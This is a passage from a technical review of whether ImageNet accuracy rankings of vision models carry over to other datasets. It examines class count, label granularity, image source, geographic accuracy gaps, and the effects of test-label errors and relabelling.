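
Having few classes evidently does not by itself prevent a dataset from agreeing with ImageNet, since other researchers have found good agreement on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. Kornblith and colleagues included it among the 12 datasets on which they found a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning. Salaudeen and Hardt also found that the better ImageNet architectures tended to do better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, and the CIFAR-10 check in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) is consistent with this.

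Pretraining is the first possible explanation for the difference between these results and a correlation of −0.104. Tuggener and colleagues tested it by starting all 500 networks from ImageNet weights on every dataset except Concrete. Where pretraining cut errors sharply, as on Natural, the correlation with ImageNet also rose sharply. On Powerline, the correlation could not rise much above zero because almost no errors remained. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy improved only modestly and the correlation changed little. Pretraining also can't fully explain the difference because Kornblith and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.86 for networks trained from scratch on the five larger datasets, which included CIFAR-10.

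Short training is another possibility, since the networks all had an error of at least 18% on CIFAR-10, a poor result. Tuggener and colleagues therefore trained all 500 for 200 passes instead of 30. The best error fell below 10%, but the correlation with ImageNet also fell slightly. On Powerline and Natural, they continued training only the five best and five worst networks, which mostly stayed in order. This is a fairly easy test, because these networks were far apart to begin with. They did not extend training on ImageNet, where the networks had only ten passes, so the order there may partly reflect how quickly the networks learn. Rankings can change late in training, as Wen and colleagues saw with optimisers for language models.

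To test the effect of low resolution, Tuggener and colleagues gave the networks a stem made for CIFAR-10, which shrinks the picture less. Accuracy improved, but the relationship with ImageNet again stayed about the same. An unsuitable stem is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreement, though a different stem cannot restore detail that a 32-pixel picture lacks.

The choice of architectures is the one explanation they did not test, and it seems the most likely. Kornblith and colleagues, like Salaudeen and Hardt, compared designs that people had developed, selected and published, and that differ widely in how much computation they need. A network that is both larger and better designed can easily do better on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Tuggener and colleagues compared random designs that need equal amounts of computation, many of which nobody would have published. The first kind of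 comparison tests whether general progress carries over to other datasets, and the second whether ImageNet is a good guide to choosing a design within a fixed computing budget. One could test this explanation by sampling random networks at several budgets and comparing the correlation within each budget with the correlation across all of them.

### When extra size stops helping

Networks of different sizes also become harder to rank when there are few classes. *Few-Class Arena* (Cao, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested ResNets of several sizes on random subsets of ImageNet with 2 to 1,000 classes, using five subsets for each number of classes. Larger networks were still more accurate when they had been trained on all 1,000 classes and were re-tested on a few, but they were no longer reliably better when trained only on the few classes in the test.

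In their CIFAR-100 results, ResNet-18 scored 76.1% when trained on all 100 classes, while ViT-B, a much larger vision transformer, scored 32.5%. Trained from scratch on two classes, they scored 96.3% and 95.9%. ResNet-50 and a small transformer, MobileViT-S, were also within a point of ResNet-18. These four scores are so close that their order is mostly noise and should not be read as a reversal. For a two-class task, however, a small network may do as well as a large one. In *Efficient Neural Network Model Selection for Few-Class Application Datasets*, Cao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this idea to produce networks up to 42% smaller than the smallest published version of a common design, with similar accuracy on a mobile robot task.

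*Few-Class Arena* also compares ten well-known models on ten datasets. The rank correlation with ImageNet, calculated from the published accuracies, ranges from −0.44 on a set of 47 textures to 0.47 on CIFAR-100. It is only 0.08 on Quickdraw, which has 345 classes of sketches, so having many classes does not guarantee agreement. These figures are rough because Cao and colleagues used ready-made weights for ImageNet but trained the models from scratch on the other datasets, changing the standard recipes as little as possible, and some models performed poorly as a result.

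Adding classes can also reverse a ranking. Deng, Berg and colleagues found this in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010), before deep learning took over the field. One of their methods trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for every class and chose the class whose classifier was most confident. Another, the nearest-neighbour method, looked for the most similar training pictures. With 200 classes, the separate classifiers were about ten percentage points more accurate. With more than 7,000, the nearest-neighbour method was ahead by about half a point, a small lead but well outside the margin of error. Deng and colleagues suggest that with thousands of classifiers, there is nearly always a wrong one that is overconfident. Modern networks train all their outputs together, so this weakness may not apply to them.

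### Fine and coarse labels

The number of classes usually changes together with their breadth. Merging classes according to the WordNet hierarchy changes their number without changing the images, so that a husky and a poodle, for example, both count as "dog".

An early study of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because it used only AlexNet. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet on the same 1.2 million images with different sets of labels, then fine-tuned it for object detection, action recognition and scene classification. With 127 broad classes instead of 1,000, the object detection score fell from 58.3 to 55.5, compared with 41.3 without pretraining, so the broad labels kept about four-fifths of the benefit. The share was similar for scene classification, which involved 397 classes. With 486 training classes, the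 network scored 1.7 points lower on object detection but 0.6 points higher on action recognition than with 1,000.

After training on the 127 broad classes, the network's features could still distinguish the original fine classes, with an accuracy only about 15% lower than after training on those classes directly. Huh and colleagues also compared using more classes with using more images per class, keeping the total number of images fixed. The results differed little. With 500,000 images, for example, the object-detection scores were 57.0 with 1,000 classes and 57.1 with 500.

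Later experiments suggest a larger role for fine labels. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, the full database, and fine-tuned it on the 1,000-class version. They made coarser pretraining labels by replacing each picture's original label, level 0, with a broader WordNet synset at each higher level. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes this procedure in detail. The most specific labels gave the best results. With only about 1,000 pretraining classes, the network was hardly better than one trained on the 1,000-class version alone, even though it was trained on about ten times as many pictures.

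Hong and colleagues explain this with cats and dogs. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", a network can succeed in training by learning the features that most cats share. Breed labels force it to learn rarer features as well, which help when the common ones are hidden or faint. Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network and idealised data, in which every broad class has one common feature and every subclass has one of its own. In their experiments with iNaturalist 2021, a collection of species photographs, the benefit also required a meaningful hierarchy and pretraining labels that fit the labels of the final task.

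The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Huh and colleagues fine-tuned for tasks that mostly have broad classes, while Hong and colleagues fine-tuned for ImageNet, which has many breeds of dog. *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020), a study of learning new classes from a handful of examples, found that the best balance between more classes and more images per class also depended on the total number of training images. With 50,000 images, the best number of classes was within the range tested, but with 500,000 it may have been above the 6,000 available.

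These experiments measure how useful a network's features are after pretraining on different labels. They don't show whether finer labels change the ranking of architectures, because the ranking would stay the same if finer labels helped every architecture equally.

### Dense branches and distance from ImageNet

Deng and colleagues measured how closely a set of classes is packed together in WordNet. For two classes i and j, they defined a distance

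h(i, j) = height of the lowest category that contains both

where the height of a category is the number of steps down to its most distant descendant. A set with a small average distance is dense. They compared three dense sets, of 134 fungi, 183 hoofed animals and 262 vehicles, with sparse sets of 200 classes.

Density had a strong effect on accuracy. Accuracy on the 200 random classes was more than three times that on the 134 fungi, even though having more classes should make the task harder. All four methods put the datasets in the same order of difficulty. One method, which recorded roughly where in the picture each pattern occurred, was the most accurate on every dataset, dense or sparse. This is the closest to a direct test of the hierarchy, but its purpose was to explain difficulty, the methods are long out of use, and the number of classes was not quite constant.

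The Insects dataset provides indirect evidence from neural networks. Its 291 classes are all species of British ground beetle, so they form a far denser group than ImageNet's classes as a whole. Even so, the 500 random networks ranked almost identically on both datasets. The milestone architectures also kept their order on ImageNot, which has broader classes than ImageNet and no cluster like the dog breeds. So density need not change a ranking when there are hundreds of classes. It might matter more with few classes, because a single pair of similar classes makes up a large part of the task.

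Where classes lie relative to ImageNet's own is a separate matter. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built five datasets of 1,000 classes each from the full ImageNet database. The classes in each dataset are further from ImageNet's than those in the one before. The measure is Lin similarity,

sim(a, b) = 2 · IC(c) / [IC(a) + IC(b)]

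where c is the lowest category that contains both a and b. IC, the information content, is −log p, and p is the share of all WordNet concepts in the database that fall under the category. Two breeds of cat share a narrow category with a high information content, so their similarity is high. A cat and a teapot share only a very broad one, so theirs is close to zero. A new class counts as near to ImageNet if it is similar to at least one ImageNet class.

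The datasets in this design differ in where their classes sit in WordNet, but they have the same number of classes, image source and labelling method, and about 1.1 million training images each. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested 31 networks already trained on ImageNet and kept their features fixed, so their comparison cannot show how the architectures would rank if trained from scratch on the distant classes.

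### An experiment that would isolate the hierarchy

No published study seems to have trained a range of modern architectures from scratch on datasets with the same number of classes but different taxonomies. Most of the material for one already exists. The full ImageNet database has enough classes for three kinds of dataset, each with 100 classes and the same number of images per class:

- A dense set takes all its classes from one branch, such as 100 of the dog breeds.
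- A sparse set takes classes from branches that are far apart.
- A coarse set uses broad categories such as "dog" or "boat", and each class mixes pictures from several of its subclasses.

Each kind of set needs several versions. If the only dense set consisted of dogs, it would be impossible to separate the effect of density from the effect of traits specific to dogs, such as fur, so there should also be dense sets of vehicles and fungi. Several sparse sets would show how much a ranking changes when only the draw of classes changes. If two sparse sets had a rank correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.6 with the dense sets, density would be a likely cause of the difference. If the sparse sets also had a correlation of only 0.6 with each other, their correlation with the dense sets would not be evidence for an effect of density.

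Dense sets are also harder, and difficulty alone might change the model rankings. To check this, a researcher could use a score from Cao and colleagues to look for dense and sparse sets of similar difficulty before training any models. The score compares how similar a class's images are to each other with how similar they are to those of the nearest other class. Its correlation with the best accuracy on small ImageNet subsets was about 0.9.

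A stricter version would change only the labels. The researcher would merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 groups of ten, once by joining neighbours in WordNet and once at random. The two resulting datasets would have the same images, the same number of classes and nearly the same class sizes. If the architectures' rankings differed by more than the variation between repeated training runs, the grouping would have to be the cause. Random groups are an extreme case, since no real class list combines things as unrelated as huskies and teapots, so a stable ranking would be more informative than a change.

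The networks should include random designs that need equal amounts of computation as well as the milestone architectures, because the two kinds gave such different results on CIFAR-10. Training on the 100-class datasets would be feasible, because Tuggener and colleagues trained about 7,500 small networks in 85 days of computing time on a single graphics processor, or less than three days on 32.

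## Where the images come from and what the task is

ImageNet and all 12 datasets in the comparison by Kornblith, Shlens and Le consist of pictures collected from the web. Hospitals, farms and wildlife surveys usually take their own pictures, with their own equipment and for one purpose. On several datasets of this kind, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy perform little or no better. It is hard to tell whether the source of the images is the reason, because the tasks also differ from ImageNet's.

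### Six datasets made for an application

The main evidence comes from *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, in which Alex Fang, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt used six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical work. Four come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
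| Caltech Camera Traps-20 | Name the animal in front of an automatic camera | 15 | 14,071 | Accuracy |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina | 5 | 2,930 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | Macro F1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Tell melanoma from harmless skin lesions | 2 | 46,372 | AUC |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Tell healthy leaves from four diseases | 5 | 17,118 | Accuracy |
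| EuroSAT | Name the land use in a satellite image | 10 | 21,600 | Accuracy |

F1 combines the share of a network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average F1 over all classes.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet weights, from AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet) to EfficientNet B4 (83.4%), including three vision transformers. For each network and dataset they tried 60 combinations of optimiser, learning-rate schedule, learning rate and weight decay, and kept the best. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain their results. It is harder to rule out in the chest X-ray comparison, which used fixed settings.

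### Little progress above 70% accuracy

Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better. Much of this trend came from the five weakest networks, and among the 14 with more than 70% on ImageNet it nearly disappeared on most of the datasets.

| Dataset | Pearson r with ImageNet, 14 networks | Slope, 14 networks | Spearman's rho with ImageNet, all 19 | Spearman's rho with the other five datasets, all 19 |
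|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Retina | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Proteins | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| EuroSAT | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The slope is the number of points gained on the dataset per point gained on ImageNet, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100. At a slope of 0.05, a gain of ten points on ImageNet corresponds to a gain of half a point on the new task. For proteins, the same ImageNet gain corresponds to about three points.

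VGG-16, a design from 2014, scores 73.4% on ImageNet, ten points less than EfficientNet B4. It still beat EfficientNet B4 on camera traps, retinas, cassava leaves and satellite images, though only barely on the last two. But the newer ConvNeXt-tiny, which scores 82.5% on ImageNet, ranked first of the 19 models on camera traps, retinas and melanoma.

Testing a narrow range of models lowers a correlation by itself. But Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested a similarly narrow range of networks and found a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning. Averaging over 12 datasets helped raise that figure, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears.

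The last column of the table compares each dataset with the average of the other five, after a transformation that puts their scores on a common scale. On camera traps, retinas and leaves, this average predicted the order of the networks much better than ImageNet did. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest using the average over such datasets as a benchmark. However, the agreement may not come from the architectures, because each network started from its own ImageNet weights, the same ones on all six datasets, and some sets of weights may be better starting points than others.

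### Telling a solved task from a failure to transfer

A flat line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on another dataset can mean two things. The task may be so easy that even mediocre networks do about as well as possible, which is called saturation. Or there may be plenty of room for improvement, but networks that do better on ImageNet still score no higher. Fang and colleagues give MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as an example of saturation. A network with mediocre ImageNet accuracy already gets 99% on MNIST, so a better one can gain almost nothing.

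EuroSAT is close to saturation. Every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet scored above 98.5% on EuroSAT, so the slope of zero is hardly evidence that ImageNet rankings fail to transfer.

For the other datasets, the researchers needed proof that higher scores were possible. Kaggle's leaderboards can provide it, because many teams compete for the highest score on the same hidden test images, using any method they like. If a winning team scores well above a carefully tuned ImageNet network, that network's score was not the highest possible.

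The retina competition shows how this works. Clinicians had graded each picture from 0 (no disease) to 4, and Kaggle scored the entries by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of pictures that the clinicians graded i and the network graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Mistaking a 0 for a 4 carries sixteen times the penalty of mistaking it for a 1.

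On pictures held back from the public training data, the 14 better networks all had a kappa between 0.913 and 0.930. By itself, this could be saturation. Fang and colleagues then trained three networks with larger input images, stronger data augmentation and extra pictures from a 2015 competition, and submitted them to Kaggle. ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896 on the hidden test set, and ResNet-152 scored 0.890, although their ImageNet accuracies are 76.1%, 80.4% and 78.3%. (Scores on the hidden test set are lower in general, so they cannot be compared with the earlier range.)

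Changes in training made a larger difference. ResNet-50 reached 0.867 with only cropping and flipping as augmentation, and adding rotations and colour changes raised this by about 0.03. The winning team's Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.927 alone, 0.03 higher than the researchers got with the same architecture, and 0.936 when combined with the team's other networks. Scores on the task could therefore still improve, and better training improved them, while four more points of ImageNet accuracy made no difference.

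The evidence for the leaf dataset is similar, but there is less of it. The winner of that competition reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for a MobileNet, 88.8% for a vision transformer and 91.3% for the three combined. The winning solution in the protein competition used a single DenseNet-121, which scores only 74.4% on ImageNet, with an additional training method.

Whether an ImageNet ranking appears to transfer also depends on the score. The melanoma results hardly improve with ImageNet accuracy when measured by AUC, but they follow it more closely when measured by plain accuracy. Only 8.8% of the pictures show melanoma, so a network that calls every lesion harmless is right 91% of the time. AUC is the better measure here, as Fang and colleagues argue, because it depends on whether the network rates the dangerous lesions as more suspicious than the harmless ones. Researchers should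 check that the score reflects what users need before concluding that a ranking does or does not transfer.

### Class count, training-set size and network size

Fang and colleagues considered three other explanations for why their results differed from the earlier ones, and rejected all three.

The first is the number of classes, which ranges from 2 to 28 in their datasets and is higher in most of the earlier ones. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and accuracy on it again rose strongly with ImageNet accuracy when they ran it through their own procedure. This shows that the tuning and the choice of networks did not cause the flat lines. It is only one counterexample to the class-count explanation, though, and Tuggener and colleagues found that the number of classes had a clear effect among networks with equal computing budgets.

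Training-set size is a less likely cause, because the six datasets have between about 3,000 and 46,000 training images, well within the range of the earlier 12.

The third explanation is that larger networks do better, whatever their ImageNet accuracy, but size was also a poor predictor. The best network on proteins, DenseNet-121, has 8 million weights. The two VGG networks had seemed to support the explanation because they have over 130 million weights each and did better than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

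### The web-scraping conjecture

After setting these aside, Fang and colleagues conjecture that the source of the images is what matters. If a test set comes from the web, a large enough network trained on enough web pictures will have seen similar images. There is no such guarantee for retina scans, even if the training data includes the whole web. Architectures that get better at learning from web pictures could therefore keep improving on web datasets but stall on datasets such as retina scans.

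Their results with CLIP fit this only partly. CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions, so it should have little advantage on images from elsewhere. Yet the largest CLIP network they fine-tuned, which has 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, more than any of the 19, beat all of them on all six datasets. On camera traps it scored 83.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best of the 19, though it is also a larger network and takes larger pictures. With the same architecture, CLIP's weights made retina results worse but improved results on camera traps, proteins and leaves, so training on web pictures can evidently help with some images from other sources.

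Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, found a weak relationship between ImageNet accuracy and performance on ecological tasks among more recent networks. He tested 46 networks on nine tasks, such as identifying pressed plants, plankton and animals in camera-trap pictures. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average score, and the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was 0.55. Stevens concludes that in about 22% of pairs, the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on the ecological tasks. The true share is probably higher, because the formula he used holds for Kendall's tau, not Spearman's rho.

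Stevens compared networks trained on very different data and kept their features fixed. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in living things, matched the general-purpose DINOv2's average ecological score of 41.7, although it was almost seven points behind on ImageNet. This is better evidence about training data than about architectures. One of the nine tasks also relies on the web, for videos of mammals. SigLIP 2, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the leading networks of each family, also had the highest ecological average.

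### Fréchet inception distance

To measure how far each dataset is from ImageNet, Fang and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers often use to compare computer-generated pictures with real ones. An Inception network trained on ImageNet turns every picture into a list of features. For each of the two collections, one then calculates the average μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, a table of how the features vary together. The distance is

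FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. The first term compares typical pictures and the second compares the variety around them. Two collections with the same average and the same covariance have a distance of zero. Because the result also depends on the number of pictures, the researchers took 3,662 from each dataset, the size of the smallest one.

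All six datasets were further from ImageNet than 11 of the 12 earlier web datasets. The six distances ranged from 152 for EuroSAT to 231 for proteins, while those 11 lay between 40 and 143. The twelfth, the aircraft dataset, was at 183, further than the satellite images, the camera traps and the cassava leaves.

Within the six datasets, however, distance from ImageNet did not predict which ones would follow it. The protein images are the furthest away and have the steepest slope. The cassava images, at a distance of 179, are ordinary photographs of plants, yet their slope is close to zero. The slope tends to rise with distance (rho = 0.49), but six points are far too few to establish a trend.

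The protein slope depends heavily on one weak transformer, DeiT-tiny. Without it, the slope falls from 0.29 to about 0.01. All three transformers scored below 62 on proteins, while the 11 convolutional networks above 70% on ImageNet all scored over 67. Among those 11 alone, the slope is still higher for proteins, at 0.12, than for leaves, where it is slightly negative. But for protein images, the type of network mattered far more than its ImageNet accuracy.

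Image distance alone is unlikely to predict well whether model rankings transfer. FID does not use the labels, so it would not change if the EuroSAT images were given a much harder set of classes. It also does not measure how much room for improvement is left on a dataset. Its features come from a network trained on ImageNet, which may have learned to discard the details that distinguish one leaf disease from another.

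Network rankings can differ even between datasets of the same kind of image. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) covers capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. Networks fine-tuned on one collection of these images ranked similarly on that collection and a second one (rho = 0.70), but their rankings on the first and a third were only weakly correlated (0.19). Since rankings can differ this much between two sets of capsule images, a weak correlation between rankings on ImageNet and a medical dataset is not necessarily due to the difference between web photographs and medical images.

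### Household objects from around the world

A cleaner test of the source would keep ordinary objects and ordinary cameras, but use pictures that nobody had collected from the web. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Generalization on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, came close to this with Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections of household objects from many countries. Both are crowdsourced, meaning that many people took and labelled the pictures. The researchers matched their classes to ImageNet's and re-tested 98 networks without further training. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*

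ImageNet accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation in average accuracy on Dollar Street, so networks that were better on ImageNet were usually better on these pictures too. This counts against the idea that purpose-made images are enough to remove the correlation. But the comparison with the six application datasets is loose, because Richards and colleagues re-tested networks instead of fine-tuning them, and their 98 networks varied more in quality.

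The size of the improvements carried over less well. Each additional point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points on three standard tests that use drawings, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses.

Accuracy also differed by region, which the average does not show. Richards and colleagues measured the largest accuracy gap between any two regions, which was between Europe and Africa. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European pictures as for African ones, and the gap more than tripled from the weakest networks to the best. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions. The corresponding gaps were smaller, at 5.0 and 6.5 points, but better networks did not close them.

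Some of the widening gap between regions on Dollar Street is arithmetic, because a network that recognises almost nothing cannot have a large gap. Suppose that accuracy rises from 10% to 40% in Europe and from 5% to 20% in Africa. Accuracy has quadrupled in both places, but the gap has also grown from 5 points to 20. Inequality has therefore grown if one compares differences, but not if one compares ratios. Somebody choosing a network for African households can largely trust the ranking of networks, but should expect a much smaller gain in correct answers than the same switch would bring in Europe.

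More representative training data helped more than better networks did. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street's training pictures. Average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The gap also fell on GeoDE, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, although GeoDE was not used in the retraining. Much of the accuracy gain on Dollar Street probably came from learning that dataset's class list, but the improvement on GeoDE suggests that the network also learned something more general.

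Regional gaps also occur in other visual tasks. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the model with the lowest overall error in reconstructing buildings had a typical error more than twice as high in East Asia as in Southeast Asia. Differences in how well the data represented each region explained little of this pattern, so balancing the data may not fully close the gaps. Anyone testing whether a ranking transfers to a varied population should report results by group and check both the order of the models and their gains within each group.

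### Changing the task and the data separately

In the six application datasets, the images and the task changed together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Two 2026 studies separate these factors better, though neither uses photographs.

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records. They used two hospital databases, with two kinds of task in each. Experts had written ten clinically meaningful tasks, on subjects such as organ failure and death. The other ten were random tasks, in which the algorithm had to predict whether an arbitrary code from the records would appear in a patient's file within an arbitrary time.

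The algorithms ranked similarly on clinical and random tasks. In the larger database, 91% of pairs of algorithms were in the same order on average, where chance would give 50%. Over all combinations of database and kind of task, agreement ranged from 76% to 92%. One algorithm always came first and the same three always came last, so most changes in rank were among the others. Rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. About 16% of comparisons on a single clinical task contradicted the average order for clinical tasks, compared with about 10% for random tasks.

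This result supports ImageNot's lesson that a task does not need to be meaningful to rank methods. It cannot show that web photographs are a good substitute for retina scans, because the random and clinical tasks used the same hospital records. The study is also small, with ten tasks of each kind per database and no repeated training runs to measure chance variation.

Model rankings are not stable across biomedical datasets. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 94 tabular biomedical datasets. The ten best models were statistically indistinguishable, and on the classification tasks the top model varied with the number of rows and columns.

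*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) kept the task the same but changed the source of the data. Language models wrote 62,899 documents on given subjects, and 24 text models had to sort them into the 21 main classes of the Library of Congress. Bommarito then compared the ranking of the models on these documents with their rankings on two human-written collections. The rank correlation was 0.87 for passages from books and 0.77 for library catalogue records, compared with 0.96 between the two human-written collections. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96 for the catalogue records.

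Accuracy levels did not carry over. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 on the synthetic documents after training on them, but only 0.32 on the book passages. Bommarito also changed the task on the same synthetic documents from classifying 21 subjects to classifying 133 genres. The best score dropped from 0.89 to 0.26, but the rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.82.

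The library study is at most an analogy for ImageNet. It shows that artificial data can preserve a model ranking when the classes stay the same, which is closer to testing on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets than to moving to medical images. The text models also kept their features fixed, so the study does not test how architectures rank after training from scratch.

The same design would work with photographs, such as camera-trap pictures. A researcher could label the pictures by species, number of animals or behaviour, train the same architectures on each set of labels, and then repeat the species task on web pictures of the same species. If the ranking of architectures changed with the labels but not with the source of the pictures, the task would be the more likely reason that rankings on application datasets differ from those on ImageNet.

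## Label errors and test-set size

Two datasets with the same kind of images and the same task can still rank models differently because some test labels are wrong or one test set is small. Random label errors mostly narrow the gaps between models' scores. A small test set adds chance error to every score, which can put two models with similar accuracy in the wrong order. The two problems make each other worse because narrower gaps take more test images to detect.

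### What random label errors do to a score

Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong and that the errors are random, so every image is equally likely to have one and every wrong class is equally likely to appear. A model with a true accuracy of a can then get credit in two ways. The label is right on a share 1 − e of the images, and the model names the class correctly on a share a of these. On the mislabelled images, a correct answer earns nothing, but a wrong answer may happen to match the wrong label. With K classes, the chance of such a match is 1/(K − 1). Together,

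measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

The table applies this to two models when 30% of the labels are wrong.

| | True value | Measured, 1,000 classes | Measured, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 57% | 40% | 53% |
| Accuracy of model B | 85% | 60% | 64% |
| B's lead in points | 28 | 20 | 11 |
| B's accuracy divided by A's | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.21 |

Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from the other's gives

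measured lead = true lead × [1 − eK/(K − 1)]

The factor in brackets is the same for every pair of models, so all gaps shrink in proportion and the ranking stays the same as long as the factor is positive. It stays positive until the error rate reaches 50% with two classes, or 99.9% with 1,000. With 1,000 classes, relative improvement is also almost unchanged, because wrong predictions very rarely match wrong labels. With two classes, such matches raise the weaker model's measured accuracy more, so the ratio of the stronger model's accuracy to the weaker's falls.

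The measured values for 1,000 classes are close to what AlexNet and EfficientNet V2-L scored on ImageNot. This does not show that 30% of ImageNot's labels are wrong, because the formula covers only errors in the test labels. The networks also learned from ImageNot's noisy training labels, which may have lowered their true accuracy, and ImageNot's classes and images differ from ImageNet's.

### When label errors favour one model

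Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models if they fall more heavily on one model's correct answers. As an invented example with two classes, suppose that only model B is right on 8% of the images and only model A is right on another 6%, so B is two points ahead. If the labels are right on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, B gets credit for 6.2% of all images (5.6% from the first group and 0.6% from the second) and A for 7.8%, so A appears 1.6 points better. This could happen if A had learned from training labels with the same mistakes as the test labels, or if the errors were concentrated in a few classes, such as snakes, that B recognises better than A.

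ImageNet has enough wrong labels for this to matter, although estimates vary. The organisers' own check suggested that well under 1% were wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, had workers check them, and estimated that 6% of the validation labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked trained annotators to re-annotate the whole validation set and draw a box around every prominent object. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several ImageNet classes, and 3.8% show none.

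The way people check a label probably explains part of the difference. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that a label can look plausible until one sees the alternatives. A worker asked whether a picture shows a passenger car may say yes, and realize that "school bus" fits better only when it is offered. Detecting other errors takes expert knowledge. Volkov and colleagues found a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that was a sidewinder, and confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

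### ImageNet's order after relabelling

Beyer and colleagues were among the first to relabel the ImageNet validation set and compare models using the new labels. They used six models to propose classes for each image and asked five people to judge each proposal, except where all the models agreed with the original label. An image could keep several labels, and a model's prediction counted as correct if it matched any of them. They called this measure ReaL accuracy.

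Accuracy on the new labels rose more slowly with ImageNet accuracy among the better models. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 in the better half. For example, ResNet-152 was 6.7 points ahead of VGG-16 on the original labels and 5.8 ahead on the new ones. Noisy Student, one of the best models of the time, was 10.1 points ahead of ResNet-152 on the original labels, but also only 5.8 ahead on the new ones.

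The order of the models hardly changed. Beyer and colleagues published both accuracies for 30 models. Of the 435 possible pairs, only two swap places, and one more is tied on the original labels.

Some of the lost improvement came from predicting which of several correct labels ImageNet had assigned. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet classes too. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label on about 30% of these pictures, but VGG-16 matched it on 60% and Noisy Student on 71%. Both models had evidently learned the biases of the labelling process from the training set, which has the same biases, and Noisy Student had learned them better.

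ReaL's labels can include only classes that came from the original label or from one of the six models, which may slightly bias them in favour of those models and others like them. The boxes that Volkov and colleagues collected depend less on model proposals, though their annotators were also shown predictions as an optional aid.

With these newer labels, the order depends more on how the models were trained. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet object. The accuracy of the multimodal language models, such as GPT-5.4, rose by five to six points, while models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. Four of the 45 pairs of models changed order, each time with a SigLIP model overtaking EfficientNet V2 or DINOv3. SigLIP models are trained on web pictures and their captions, so they have less opportunity to pick up ImageNet's labelling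 habits. Two of the new leads are only about 0.2 points and could be due to chance, but in all four pairs the gap shifted towards SigLIP by at least a point. The order within each of the three groups of models stayed the same.

ImageNet's own labels are a fair way to rank models trained on them, but they put models trained on other sources at a disadvantage.

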